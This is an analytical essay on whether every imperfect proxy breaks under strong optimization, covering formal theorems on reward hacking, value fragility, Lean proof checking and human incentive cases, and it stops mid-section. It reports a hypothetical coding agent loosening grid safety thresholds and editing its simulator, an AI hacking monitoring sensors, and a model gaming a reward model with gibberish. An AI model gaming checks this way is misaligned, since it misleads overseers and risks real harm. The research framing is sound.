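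As x approaches 2, the true value falls much more than the proxy rises. Going from x = 1.9 to x = 1.99 raises the proxy by 0.05 and lowers the true value by 2.26. Clinics can never receive more than $2 million, which limits how far the proxy can rise. But the system can always halve the school budget again, and each halving lowers the schools' part of the true value by another 0.69.

With square roots, the same optimization also causes a decline and then a net loss, but the loss stops at about 27 per cent of the starting value. The proxy's ranking of the options, the budget and the final split are all the same. Only the value of a town without schools differs, so knowing what a proxy omits isn't enough to tell how bad the outcome will be.

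Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general model makes these assumptions:

- The true value is a continuous function that rises with every attribute.
- Every attribute costs something, and total cost can't exceed a fixed limit. Once the robot reaches the limit, it can't raise one attribute without lowering another.
- The proxy rises with each attribute it includes and ignores at least one that people value.
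- The robot can change the attributes in any way the budget allows, and it eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

They use these assumptions to prove that if the process settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

That isn't necessarily a bad outcome, so their main theorem adds two conditions. First, for any value u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and doesn't stretch to infinity. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, completely optimizing the proxy lowers the true value to u or below, however low u is.

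Among the feasible states worth at least u, compactness guarantees that one has the highest proxy score. From that state, lowering an omitted attribute slightly frees resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy score than any feasible state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. A robot that fully optimizes the proxy will therefore end up in a state worth less than u. This holds for any optimization algorithm, because the proof uses only the final proxy score.

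The town satisfies both conditions if we treat ln x and ln y as the attributes, because ln y can fall without limit. The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The true value is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the proxy is the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality, maximizing it sets those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, for a true value of about 14.1. The system starts with high diversity and well-being. In the paper's simulation, the true value rises at first and later drops below where it started, whichever two attributes the designers put in the proxy.

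The same paper proves that, near the starting point, every gain in the proxy is a real gain if the proxy includes the attributes that currently give the most value for the resources they use and the robot wastes no resources. This happens when the town moves its first dollars to clinics. The proxy would therefore look good in a test of small changes, even though optimizing it completely would be disastrous.

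### When does maximizing the proxy make things worse?

A NeurIPS reviewer summarized the theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) as showing, roughly, that an optimal agent performs arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad. The meta-review was positive overall but included a concern about how far the results apply to real settings.

The philosopher Neth concludes in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong test, because it can hold even when maximizing the proxy does no harm. In Neth's example, people value x + y, the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither attribute can go below zero, and the proxy is x. Maximizing the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total value of 4.25. That is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), with a value of 6, but a small gain if it started at (2, 2), with a value of 4. The lower limit on y prevents further damage.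 A law setting a minimum for school spending could do the same for the town. If the minimum were $500,000, maximizing spending on clinics would leave the town exactly as well off as at the start, and any minimum between $500,000 and $1.5 million would leave it better off.

Compactness can also fail when the proxy does harm. It rules out any value function with a lower limit, but a proxy can make things worse even when there is a limit to how bad they can get, as in the square-root version of the town.

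Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. The state that maximizes the proxy then can't be the best one, though it may still be better than the present. *Actual Balance*, a stronger condition, holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state in which it falls to the minimum is worse than today's. Fully optimizing the proxy then produces a state worse than today's.

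Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it is the condition that the robot's final state is worse than its starting state, but it is specific enough for a critic to check. In Neth's example, a university department maximizes its number of publications. Most academics would say that if the papers had no significance at all, the department would be worse off than it is now, however many it published, so Actual Balance holds for this proxy. It does not hold for some other proxies. Suppose people value x + 2y, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y. A unit of budget always does more good when spent on y, so a robot that ignores x reaches the best possible state.

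So a proxy can omit something people care about without failing under unlimited optimization. However, Neth thinks Actual Balance is plausible for many real proxies, because the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. The result also concerns only the long run. Predicting how soon the harm begins requires further assumptions about how the robot optimizes.

### Valued things are hard to separate

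The model assumes that every valued attribute uses up some of a limited resource, so trade-offs become unavoidable once the resource runs out. It also lets the robot adjust each attribute separately. But real systems choose actions, and one action usually affects many things people care about. For example, a restaurant would struggle to get more returning customers without serving decent food.

One critic of the model accepts the theorem but rejects the assumption that attributes can be separated this freely. The critic argues that many of the things people value are highly correlated across the situations that are easy to reach, so raising one tends to raise others. The more of them a proxy includes, the more capable a system must be to raise them all without also raising the ones left out. At any given level of capability, then, there should be a margin of error within which a system optimizing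 the proxy will still do roughly what people want.

The margin for error shrinks as capability grows, because a more capable system finds more ways to separate things that usually go together. In the town example, even a proxy that ignores schools causes no net loss if the system can't raise spending on clinics above $1.5 million. But if the system can choose any split, the proxy has to give schools at least a quarter of the weight to avoid a net loss.

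Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Fewer outages usually mean a healthier grid, but a capable agent can reduce outages without making the grid healthier. Most outages in the example are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. An agent too weak to get a code change accepted couldn't alter the thresholds or the simulator.

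The critic describes a race between two effects of more capable AI. It reduces how much error in the proxy is safe, but it may also get better at learning what people want, which makes the proxy more accurate. If accuracy improves fast enough, the proxy stays within the safe margin. Otherwise, AI systems destroy much of what people value. The critic doesn't predict which will happen. The outcome depends on how easily some things people value can be achieved without others, and on whether people can still judge the results as tasks get harder. One reader replied that far more futures go wrong than right, so the burden of proof is on the optimists. But the number of possible futures doesn't show how likely each one is, and progress in learning values could make the good ones much more likely.

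The idea of a safe margin explains how a proxy can work for years and then fail without anyone changing it. But it relies on error being a single quantity, and the critic uses "error" informally, without saying how to measure it. Two proxies can have the same average error and behave very differently under strong optimization.

### Small errors everywhere or large errors in a few places

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that small differences between an AI's values and human values may be harmless. People's values also differ, and would probably still differ after long reflection. If an AI's values fell within the human range, letting it decide the future might be no worse than letting some other person decide it. A prediction of disaster therefore requires evidence that the AI's values will be too far from human values, not just that alignment will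 be imperfect.

Grace also questions the claim that human value is "fragile". Yudkowsky argued for it with examples of leaving out a single component, such as boredom, without which the ideal future might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that this shows only that value can't survive losing a component entirely. A face without a nose doesn't look human either, but AI systems that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. People make that kind of mistake when they write a list from memory, but systems that learn from large amounts of data make smaller and different mistakes.

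If Grace is right, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model describes the wrong kind of mistake, because its proxies omit components entirely. The town example partly supports this. If the proxy gives schools 45 per cent of the weight instead of 50, unlimited optimization ends with a true value of −0.01, against a best possible value of 0. There is still a breaking point, but optimizing past it lowers the true value very little. With a weight of 10 per cent, the final value is −1.02, well below the starting value.

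*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute people care about but may weigh them wrongly. In one example, a restaurant's AI optimizes for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Any outcome where raising one would lower the other is the top choice of some such proxy, even the outcome that sacrifices satisfaction completely. So a proxy can fail even when it includes everything people care about, but the very bad outcomes in this example require badly wrong weights.

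Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree that some small errors are harmless. Suppose the proxy U never differs from the true value V by more than ε in any situation. Let a be the option with the highest proxy score and b the option that is truly best. Then

V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε

If a proxy's error is at most ε for every option, the option with the highest proxy score is at most 2ε worse than the best one, however strong the optimization. This is a counterexample to the claim that every imperfect proxy breaks badly.

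Jenner and Treutlein expect a different kind of error, tiny in most situations and huge in a few. Their main example is an AI that hacks every sensor people use to monitor it, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. A model that has learned from human ratings might score ordinary situations correctly and still give this one a very high score. More training data, which Grace expects to reduce the error, wouldn't help here. The people rating the hacked situation would be fooled too, so even a perfect prediction of their ratings would give it a high score. Differences between people are much less worrying, since presumably everyone would object to the hacked sensors if they knew about them.

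Grace also wrote that it is hard to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. Cross and colleagues construct an example in which an AI controls two railway switches. Leaving both trains on the straight track is worth 0.9, diverting one is worth 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which, and diverting both causes a crash worth 0. The proxy matches these values except that it scores the crash 1, so an AI that maximizes the proxy will choose the crash.

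Twenty on-off switches have about a million possible settings. Suppose a proxy is wrong about only one setting, which it scores highest. The proxy is right more than 99.999 per cent of the time, its average error is negligible, and a test of 10,000 random settings has about a 1 per cent chance of including the faulty one. Best-of-n would pick the faulty setting about 0.1 per cent of the time with 1,000 random draws and about 60 per cent of the time with a million. A system that considers every setting would always choose it.

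Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for worlds that vary continuously. However strictly a test limits the size and frequency of a proxy's errors, some proxy passes it and still leads to the worst possible state under unlimited optimization. They construct such a proxy by adding a very narrow spike of high scores around that state. They acknowledge that it isn't natural and that the theorem doesn't show how often training would produce one.

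The dispute about faces is also about how likely this is in practice. Jenner and Treutlein object that an image generator only has to produce samples like its training data. If someone instead searches for the image that a model scores as most face-like, the result isn't a face. Defenders of Grace's example answer that nobody generates faces that way. More computing power makes a modern generator's images more realistic, and even the image it ranks as most typical is an ordinary face.

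They are right about image generators, but the comparison doesn't apply to a lab that uses a reward model. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both search for high scores, the method that fails with faces. A lab that wants answers better than any in its training data can't rely on imitation alone.

Experiments on reward models suggest that learned proxies have large errors on particular inputs. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of how well such models judge answers. They converted another language model's answers into meaningless text and trained that model to get high scores for the result. The gibberish averaged 33.6 with one conversion method and 43.8 with another, while reference answers written by GPT-5 averaged 17.5. The reward model's high accuracy on ordinary answers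 therefore didn't keep its errors small elsewhere.

The experiment was a deliberate attack, and a model that starts out writing normal sentences would rarely produce such text. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examined a case closer to normal training, using process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. Models trained on these scores achieved nearly perfect scores while their accuracy stagnated, and part of the score gain came from stylistic shortcuts. Training can therefore reach such faults even when nobody is trying to produce gibberish.

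This supports Jenner and Treutlein on the kind of error, but not on how much harm it does. When accuracy stagnates, the proxy has stopped tracking the goal, and gibberish is useless but not dangerous. Outcomes could be much worse if the system can take damaging actions, as the coding agent on the power grid can, and its proxy gives some of those actions high scores.

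## Has anyone proved that every imperfect proxy breaks?

Faulty proxies are easy to find, but proving a claim about every proxy takes a theorem, because examples alone can't do it. Of the two results that come closest, one is about whether a proxy can mislead an optimizer at all, and the other is about what happens to the qualities that an evaluation leaves out.

### When is a proxy hackable?

A policy is a rule for what a system does in each situation, and J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two available policies π and π′ such that

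J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, but not the kitchen, is unhackable. Each extra point of score means one more of those two rooms is clean, which makes up for the 1 the owner could lose if the kitchen is left dirty.

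So a proxy can leave out something valuable and still never mislead. But this one is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can also act at random, the proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and has a true reward of 1. Tossing a coin and cleaning only the attic on heads, and nothing on tails, averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward.

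Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies is rich enough, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. "Rich enough" means that the set contains an open set, which roughly means that the system can adjust its probabilities slightly in any direction. The result still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, because those sets also contain open sets.

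The proof uses the fact that a policy's total reward depends linearly on how often it takes each action in each situation. We can therefore picture a reward as an arrow in the space of these frequencies, pointing in the direction in which the reward rises fastest. Let a and b be arrows of length 1 for the proxy and the true reward, with an angle θ between them. A step in the direction a − b changes the two rewards in proportion to

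a · (a − b) = 1 − cos θ (proxy)

b · (a − b) = cos θ − 1 (true reward)

For any angle above zero, moving in some direction raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set of policies is open, a small enough step in that direction is always possible.

### A bad move exists, but would an optimizer make it?

In the same picture, this may matter little. At an angle of 1 degree, a step of length 1 in the direction a − b lowers the true reward by less than 0.01, while the best step of that length would raise it by 1. An optimizer also has no reason to step in that direction, because the proxy rises fastest along a. A step of length 1 along a raises the true reward by cos θ, which is 0.9998 at 1 degree and still 0.5 at 60 degrees. If the available policies formed a ball and the system started at its centre, the true reward would keep rising until the proxy reached its maximum.

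Real sets of policies have flat sides and corners. An optimizer that reaches a boundary may move along it to a much worse policy, as the town that measured only clinics did once it ran out of money. But whether this happens depends on the shape of the set and the starting point, and the theorem doesn't specify either.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. Under it, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, although no robot is likely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

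Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and counts one as hackable if the policy with the highest proxy score earns less true reward than the reference policy. The proxy at 60 degrees in the ball doesn't cause this net loss, so not every imperfect proxy is hackable under this definition.

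### What changes when the list of policies is finite?

Skalse and colleagues also proved that for any finite list of policies and any true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that ignores some but not all of the real differences between policies. You can find one by gradually changing the true reward into its exact opposite. Two policies must tie before they swap places in the ranking, so stopping at the first tie gives a proxy that ignores a difference without reversing any.

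*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the requirement that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on one line. Suppose a robot can spend none, half or all of its day cleaning, and charges its battery for the rest. Under any reward, more cleaning is always better, always worse or always neutral. If a proxy ties two of these policies, it ties all three, so every proxy that doesn't tie all three is either perfect or hackable. The correction is minor, because most lists of policies don't have this structure.

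The finite theorem technically applies to real AI models, because computers store numbers with limited precision and a model therefore has finitely many possible versions. But this offers limited reassurance, since the proxy in the theorem might differ from the true goal only by a single tie between two versions, and knowing that it exists doesn't help a designer who can't write down the true goal.

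It is more useful to ask how large the reversals can get. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for a related problem, in which an agent plans with an imperfect model of how the world responds to its actions. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, and the model's probabilities for what happens next are never off by more than 0.0001 in total. For planning horizons of up to about 100 steps, the model may rank two policies in the wrong order, but never when their values differ by more than 1 both in the model and in reality. This quantitative result relates the size of the model's error to how far ahead the agent can safely plan.

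### Do unmeasured qualities always suffer?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that reward hacking is structurally inevitable. They begin with five axioms that they think no alignment researcher should deny:

1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. The evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does.
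3. The agent's use of effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort.
5. When an agent can combine tools, many pairs of tools add a new dimension of quality, such as whether the agent correctly passes the output of one to the other.

Their first result uses the first four axioms and a model of how the agent divides its effort. Quality i is worth w to the designer, and more effort raises it with diminishing returns. If the evaluation measures that quality, it gives it a weight r. The agent then behaves as if the quality's weight were

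λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation measures it

(1 − λ)w if it doesn't

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 for how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, and 1 − λ is how far the agent has adopted the designer's own goal. The agent gives unmeasured qualities the least weight relative to their true worth, so it moves effort away from them. Economists had already derived this effect for employees whose employers can measure only some of their tasks.

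Suppose accuracy and clarity are equally valuable, each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent has 100 units of effort. An even split is best and gives a total value of 14.1. If the evaluation measures only accuracy, with r = 1 and λ = 0.5, the agent spends 80 units on accuracy and 20 on clarity, for a total of 13.4.

Wang and Huang prove that the outcome is worse than the ideal, but not that it is worse than before training. If the agent had originally spent 10 units on accuracy and 90 on clarity, the total would have been 12.6, and training on the flawed evaluation would have raised it. If the agent had started with an even split, the same training would have lowered the total. Greater capability can also outweigh the distortion. With 200 units of effort and the same flawed evaluation, the total is 19.0. Wang and Huang conjecture that true value rises with capability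 up to a threshold, after which the agent starts making its work harder to evaluate and the value may fall.

The result doesn't follow from the axioms alone. Suppose the evaluation is a single number, accuracy plus clarity. It has one dimension where quality has two, as the second axiom requires, yet an agent that maximizes it will split its effort evenly. Wang and Huang correctly object that a single score controls only one direction in the space of qualities, but that is enough if the true goal rises in that direction. Wahi similarly points out that compressing an objective into a single score can preserve the whole ranking a task needs. The proof therefore applies only to evaluations that give some qualities no weight, as many real ones do, and not to every evaluation simpler than the thing it evaluates.

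### Does evaluation coverage fall towards zero as agents get more tools?

Wang and Huang's second result uses the fifth axiom. If every pair of tools adds a dimension, an agent with 10 tools has at least 55 dimensions of quality, and one with 100 tools has at least 5,050. A lab that builds five checks for each tool covers up to 91 per cent of the dimensions for 10 tools and up to 10 per cent for 100. Coverage approaches zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang think this is normal, because adding a tool takes little work but testing it with all the existing ones takes a lot. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that fixed tests can't cover the vast number of ways agents can interact with their environment.

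The arithmetic is right, but it counts every pair equally. Agents may use a few pairs constantly and most pairs never, and a lab can test the common ones first. A single test of the whole task, such as checking whether the agent booked the right flight, can also catch mistakes in many pairs at once.

Wang and Huang's axioms also don't imply their conclusion that hacking gets worse without limit as coverage falls. We can extend the earlier example to many equally valuable qualities, again with λ = 0.5, and calculate how far the total value falls short of the ideal.

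| Share of qualities measured | Loss if each measured quality has weight r = 1 | Loss if the evaluation's total weight stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 44.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80.3% |

If each measured quality keeps the same weight, the loss nearly disappears when the evaluation covers few qualities, because the agent treats almost all qualities alike, as the designer would. The loss becomes severe if the same total weight is concentrated on fewer and fewer qualities. The severe case may be closer to how labs train agents, since training rewards whatever the evaluation measures, but it requires an extra assumption.

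### Which proxies survive strong optimization?

Any proxy that ranks outcomes exactly as the goal does will still work under best-of-n, just as a score that is off by a constant does. But it can fail if the system can gamble. Suppose outcomes worth 0, 10 and 16 get their squares as proxy scores, so they score 0, 100 and 256 and the ranking stays the same. An even chance of 16 or 0 scores 128 on average, while a certain 10 scores 100. A system that maximizes the average score will therefore take the gamble, even though it is worth only 8 on average.

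This can't happen when there are only two outcomes. If a game ends in a win or a loss and the goal is to win, the policy that wins most often gets the highest average score on any proxy that scores wins above losses. Chess also has draws, which count as half a point in tournaments. A program that scored draws as losses would take too many risks. With the right scores, more optimization produces a stronger player. Programs trained only on the results of games against themselves have become far better than any human.

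A defender of the universal objection could reply that the result of a game isn't a proxy, because winning is the goal. That is fair, but it means the defender can't use the objection to reject a proposal until someone shows that the proposal's measure and goal differ. The guarantee also has limits. A parent playing chess with a child may care more about the child enjoying the game than about winning, and a program that could edit the stored position would have an easier way to win than playing well.

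Formal proof checking is a more important example. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, and mathematicians mostly use one called Lean. The goal is a valid proof of a theorem, and the proxy is acceptance by Lean's checker. If the checker is correct, anything it accepts is a valid proof, no matter how hard a system searches for something that will pass.

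In 2026 AI systems searched very hard for proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 years of work. By contrast, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In November, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. According to Maier (2026) in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge released only the code, without a paper.

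Within about a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logged the checks. All 175,187 modules compiled, the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and independently written checkers also accepted the proof. An enormous search against a fixed test had produced a correct proof, which is what the test was for. The gibberish that got top scores from a leading reward model came from a far smaller search.

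### What can still go wrong with a checked proof?

The checker only guarantees the statement in the code, which may not be the one people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, includes a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A false statement has no proof, so a misstatement that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, because a strong search would find the easy proof.

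In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Some statements are also hard to check. Axiom, an AI company, formalized the classification of finite simple groups, and understanding its statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. The Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, already contained a statement that experts had vetted, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

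A correct formal proof also doesn't show that an accompanying written proof is right. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, with its formal version in Lean, and finds that the two don't correspond. An AI system that turns a written argument into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it can replace a faulty step with a different one that works.

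The checker itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), explains that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel, the small program that does the final verification of every proof. The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker, by exploiting an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug.

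Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist known for work on another proof assistant, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knows of no independent checker that has caught an error a kernel missed. De Moura replies that getting past both programs took two separate bugs, so independent checks still work if people keep them up to date.

Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of the bug report. They later added a checker called con-leche, which de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The checker comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming set theory is consistent. The remaining risk is mostly in the software that compiles and runs it, so the developers also made a version in another programming language. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Riemann con leche*, con-leche's author,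 Breitner (2026), says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

The Collatz episode partly supports the universal objection, since a capable search found a fault in a check that people had trusted for years. But Lean's developers could fix the bug and add a new checker they had proved reliable, because they had an exact definition of a valid proof. Nobody has an exact definition of a helpful answer against which to check a reward model.

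### A true theorem that nobody understands

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and passing Lean's check is a poor proxy for that goal. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but considers this an appeal to authority, because knowing that a theorem is true would require studying the proof. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a form others can follow.

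The program committee of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, believes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In response, the conference limits each author to five submissions and requires a video in which an author explains the work. A correct proof used to be good evidence that a paper's authors understood the problem. It is now weaker evidence of that, but a checked proof is still as good evidence as before that the theorem is true.

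### Could the right definition withstand optimization?

In *Why Agent Foundations? An Overly Abstract Explanation* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that some concepts have a "true name", a mathematical definition accurate enough that people can optimize hard for it without it breaking. On this view, proof checking is not a lucky exception. Running into Goodhart's law is a sign that someone has used the wrong definition, and alignment researchers should look for the right ones.

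One of Wentworth's examples is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Suppose a system has to keep secret a number x that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. If the designer measures leaks by correlation, the system could publish x² and get a perfect score, because x and x² are uncorrelated. An outsider would still learn whether x is zero. Mutual information would be above zero here, since it is zero only when the published number reveals nothing about x.

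Skalse and colleagues' impossibility theorem is compatible with this view. In a rich set of policies, a useful proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the goal does, and a true name would do that. But there are good reasons to doubt that designers can rely on finding one:

- Many goals may not have a single right definition. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. "Helpful" and "good for people" are much vaguer than mathematical writing.
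- A wrong definition can look right until someone optimizes for it, as the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem does to a casual reader.
- A correct definition still needs a measurement. Lean has the whole proof in front of it, but a designer usually has to estimate mutual information from samples, and the estimate is another proxy that a system could exploit.

True names are therefore a good answer to the claim that every measure must break, but so far they have helped little with the goals that matter most in alignment.

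### What is left of "every"?

When a system can vary its behaviour freely, every useful proxy that ranks policies differently from the goal allows at least one change that raises the score but serves the goal less well. This result is proven and nearly universal, but it doesn't establish any of the four degrees of failure, because the optimizer may never make that change and the change may do almost no harm. Designers can rarely match the goal's ranking exactly, so they can't expect to remove every such change by improving the proxy. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who keep optimizing a reward have to restrict the available policies or control the optimization.

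## Do people and firms pursue proxies without catastrophe?

The charge that "every proxy breaks under strong optimization" proves too much depends on the pursuit of proxies having been mostly benign. People have long pursued proxies through wages, exams and quotas, so there is plenty of experience to check this against. We need that experience because a theorem can prove that an imperfect proxy allows harmful changes, but not how often they happen or how bad they are.

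### Why haven't corporations destroyed the world?

Grace takes the basic argument that superhuman AI would cause a catastrophe and rewrites it with corporations in place of AI systems. In outline, it then goes like this:

1. Corporations are likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is profitable.
2. Their goals are likely to be about as bad for people as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify human values, and a goal such as "maximize company revenue" may work well until a company has enough influence to pursue it in ways that blatantly harm society.
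3. Corporations with bad goals will take control of the future, either suddenly or by gradually gaining power and resources.

The step about goals concerns proxies, since revenue is a proxy for being useful to people. Grace accepts that the problems the argument raises about corporations are real, but notes that people don't generally think they will end humanity. A defender could answer that corporations are made of humans, who can rein them in, or that corporations aren't smart or coherent enough to take over. Grace replies that the original argument must then include these differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

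That is a fair demand, but corporations are a less direct test of proxies than they seem. A corporation would destroy the world only if all three steps held, so humanity could survive corporations with terrible goals if they lacked the power to destroy it. Better evidence comes from cases where someone measured both the proxy and what it stood for.

### Paying by the windscreen

In 1994 Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, began moving its installers from hourly wages to piece rates. It paid them about $20 for each piece of glass they fitted, with a guaranteed minimum of roughly $11 an hour. The number of pieces is a proxy for the sound, profitable work Safelite wants, and installers paid by the piece might rush.

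Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, followed 3,707 installers at Safelite over 19 months. The company phased in piece rates, so most installers worked under both systems, and Lazear could compare each person's output before and after the switch, adjusting for season and year. The same installer fitted about 20 per cent more glass under piece rates. Productive installers also became less likely to leave than unproductive ones. With such changes in the workforce included, output per worker rose by 36 per cent, or 44 per cent in the version Lazear later published.

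Those figures only show that the proxy rose. But a given installer's pay rose by 9.6 per cent, about half as much as their output, so each job cost Safelite less in wages. Quality also had some protection, because bad fitting usually shows up quickly as a broken windscreen, which the installer responsible has to replace unpaid, buying the new glass themselves. Safelite therefore seems to have got more of what it wanted, with no sign that the proxy failed.

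Lazear doesn't conclude that piece rates are good in general. Companies that keep hourly wages presumably find that measuring output would cost too much or that quality would suffer. *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives* describes a field experiment at a tree-planting company in which piece rates also raised productivity by 20 per cent, but a count of trees doesn't measure how carefully the workers planted them.

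*Analyzing Compensation Methods in Manufacturing* reports that when four factories gave up piece rates, their workers did worse on tasks that were easy to observe and better on tasks that were hard to observe, and profits rose. The factories had also adopted modern manufacturing methods, which may explain some of the extra profit. Still, the results suggest that piece rates had raised the output managers could see while lowering overall profits compared with hourly or group pay.

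### Teachers who changed the answers

In 1996 Chicago's public schools began attaching serious consequences to a test they had mainly used to inform parents and teachers how children were doing. A school went on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached national norms in reading. Pupils in three grades had to meet minimum standards to move up a year. Some teachers and administrators cheated, for example by changing pupils' answers.

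In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating. One was a class whose scores jumped one year and then rose very little, or fell, the next. The other was an unlikely pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of hard questions. The two signs are almost unrelated in honest classrooms, so an excess of classrooms with both suggests cheating. They estimate that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms a year. After the 1996 reforms, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms, but not in average or better ones.

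In 2002 the school system let researchers retest more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions, a few weeks after the normal test. The table shows the average reading gain since the previous year, in test points.

| Classrooms | Gain on the normal test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Bad teachers suspected of cheating | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Good teachers, no sign of cheating | 20.6 | 21.1 |
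| All Chicago classrooms | 14.3 | – |

Ranking reading teachers by the normal test would have put the likely cheats first, although their pupils had made only ordinary progress. The top scores no longer tracked real progress. The test also failed to reveal that pupils of the suspected bad teachers had actually gained about half as much as the average class.

Cheating accounted for at most 10 per cent of Chicago's citywide test-score gains between 1993 and 1999, according to the Chicago Reporter's coverage of an earlier version of the research. The remaining gains don't necessarily reflect learning, because schools can also raise scores by neglecting untested subjects or by placing more pupils in special education, where their scores may not count. But Jacob and Levitt cite several studies suggesting that policies like Chicago's can raise achievement, and nothing in their data suggests that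 pupils across the city learned less than before.

### Hospitals that met their targets

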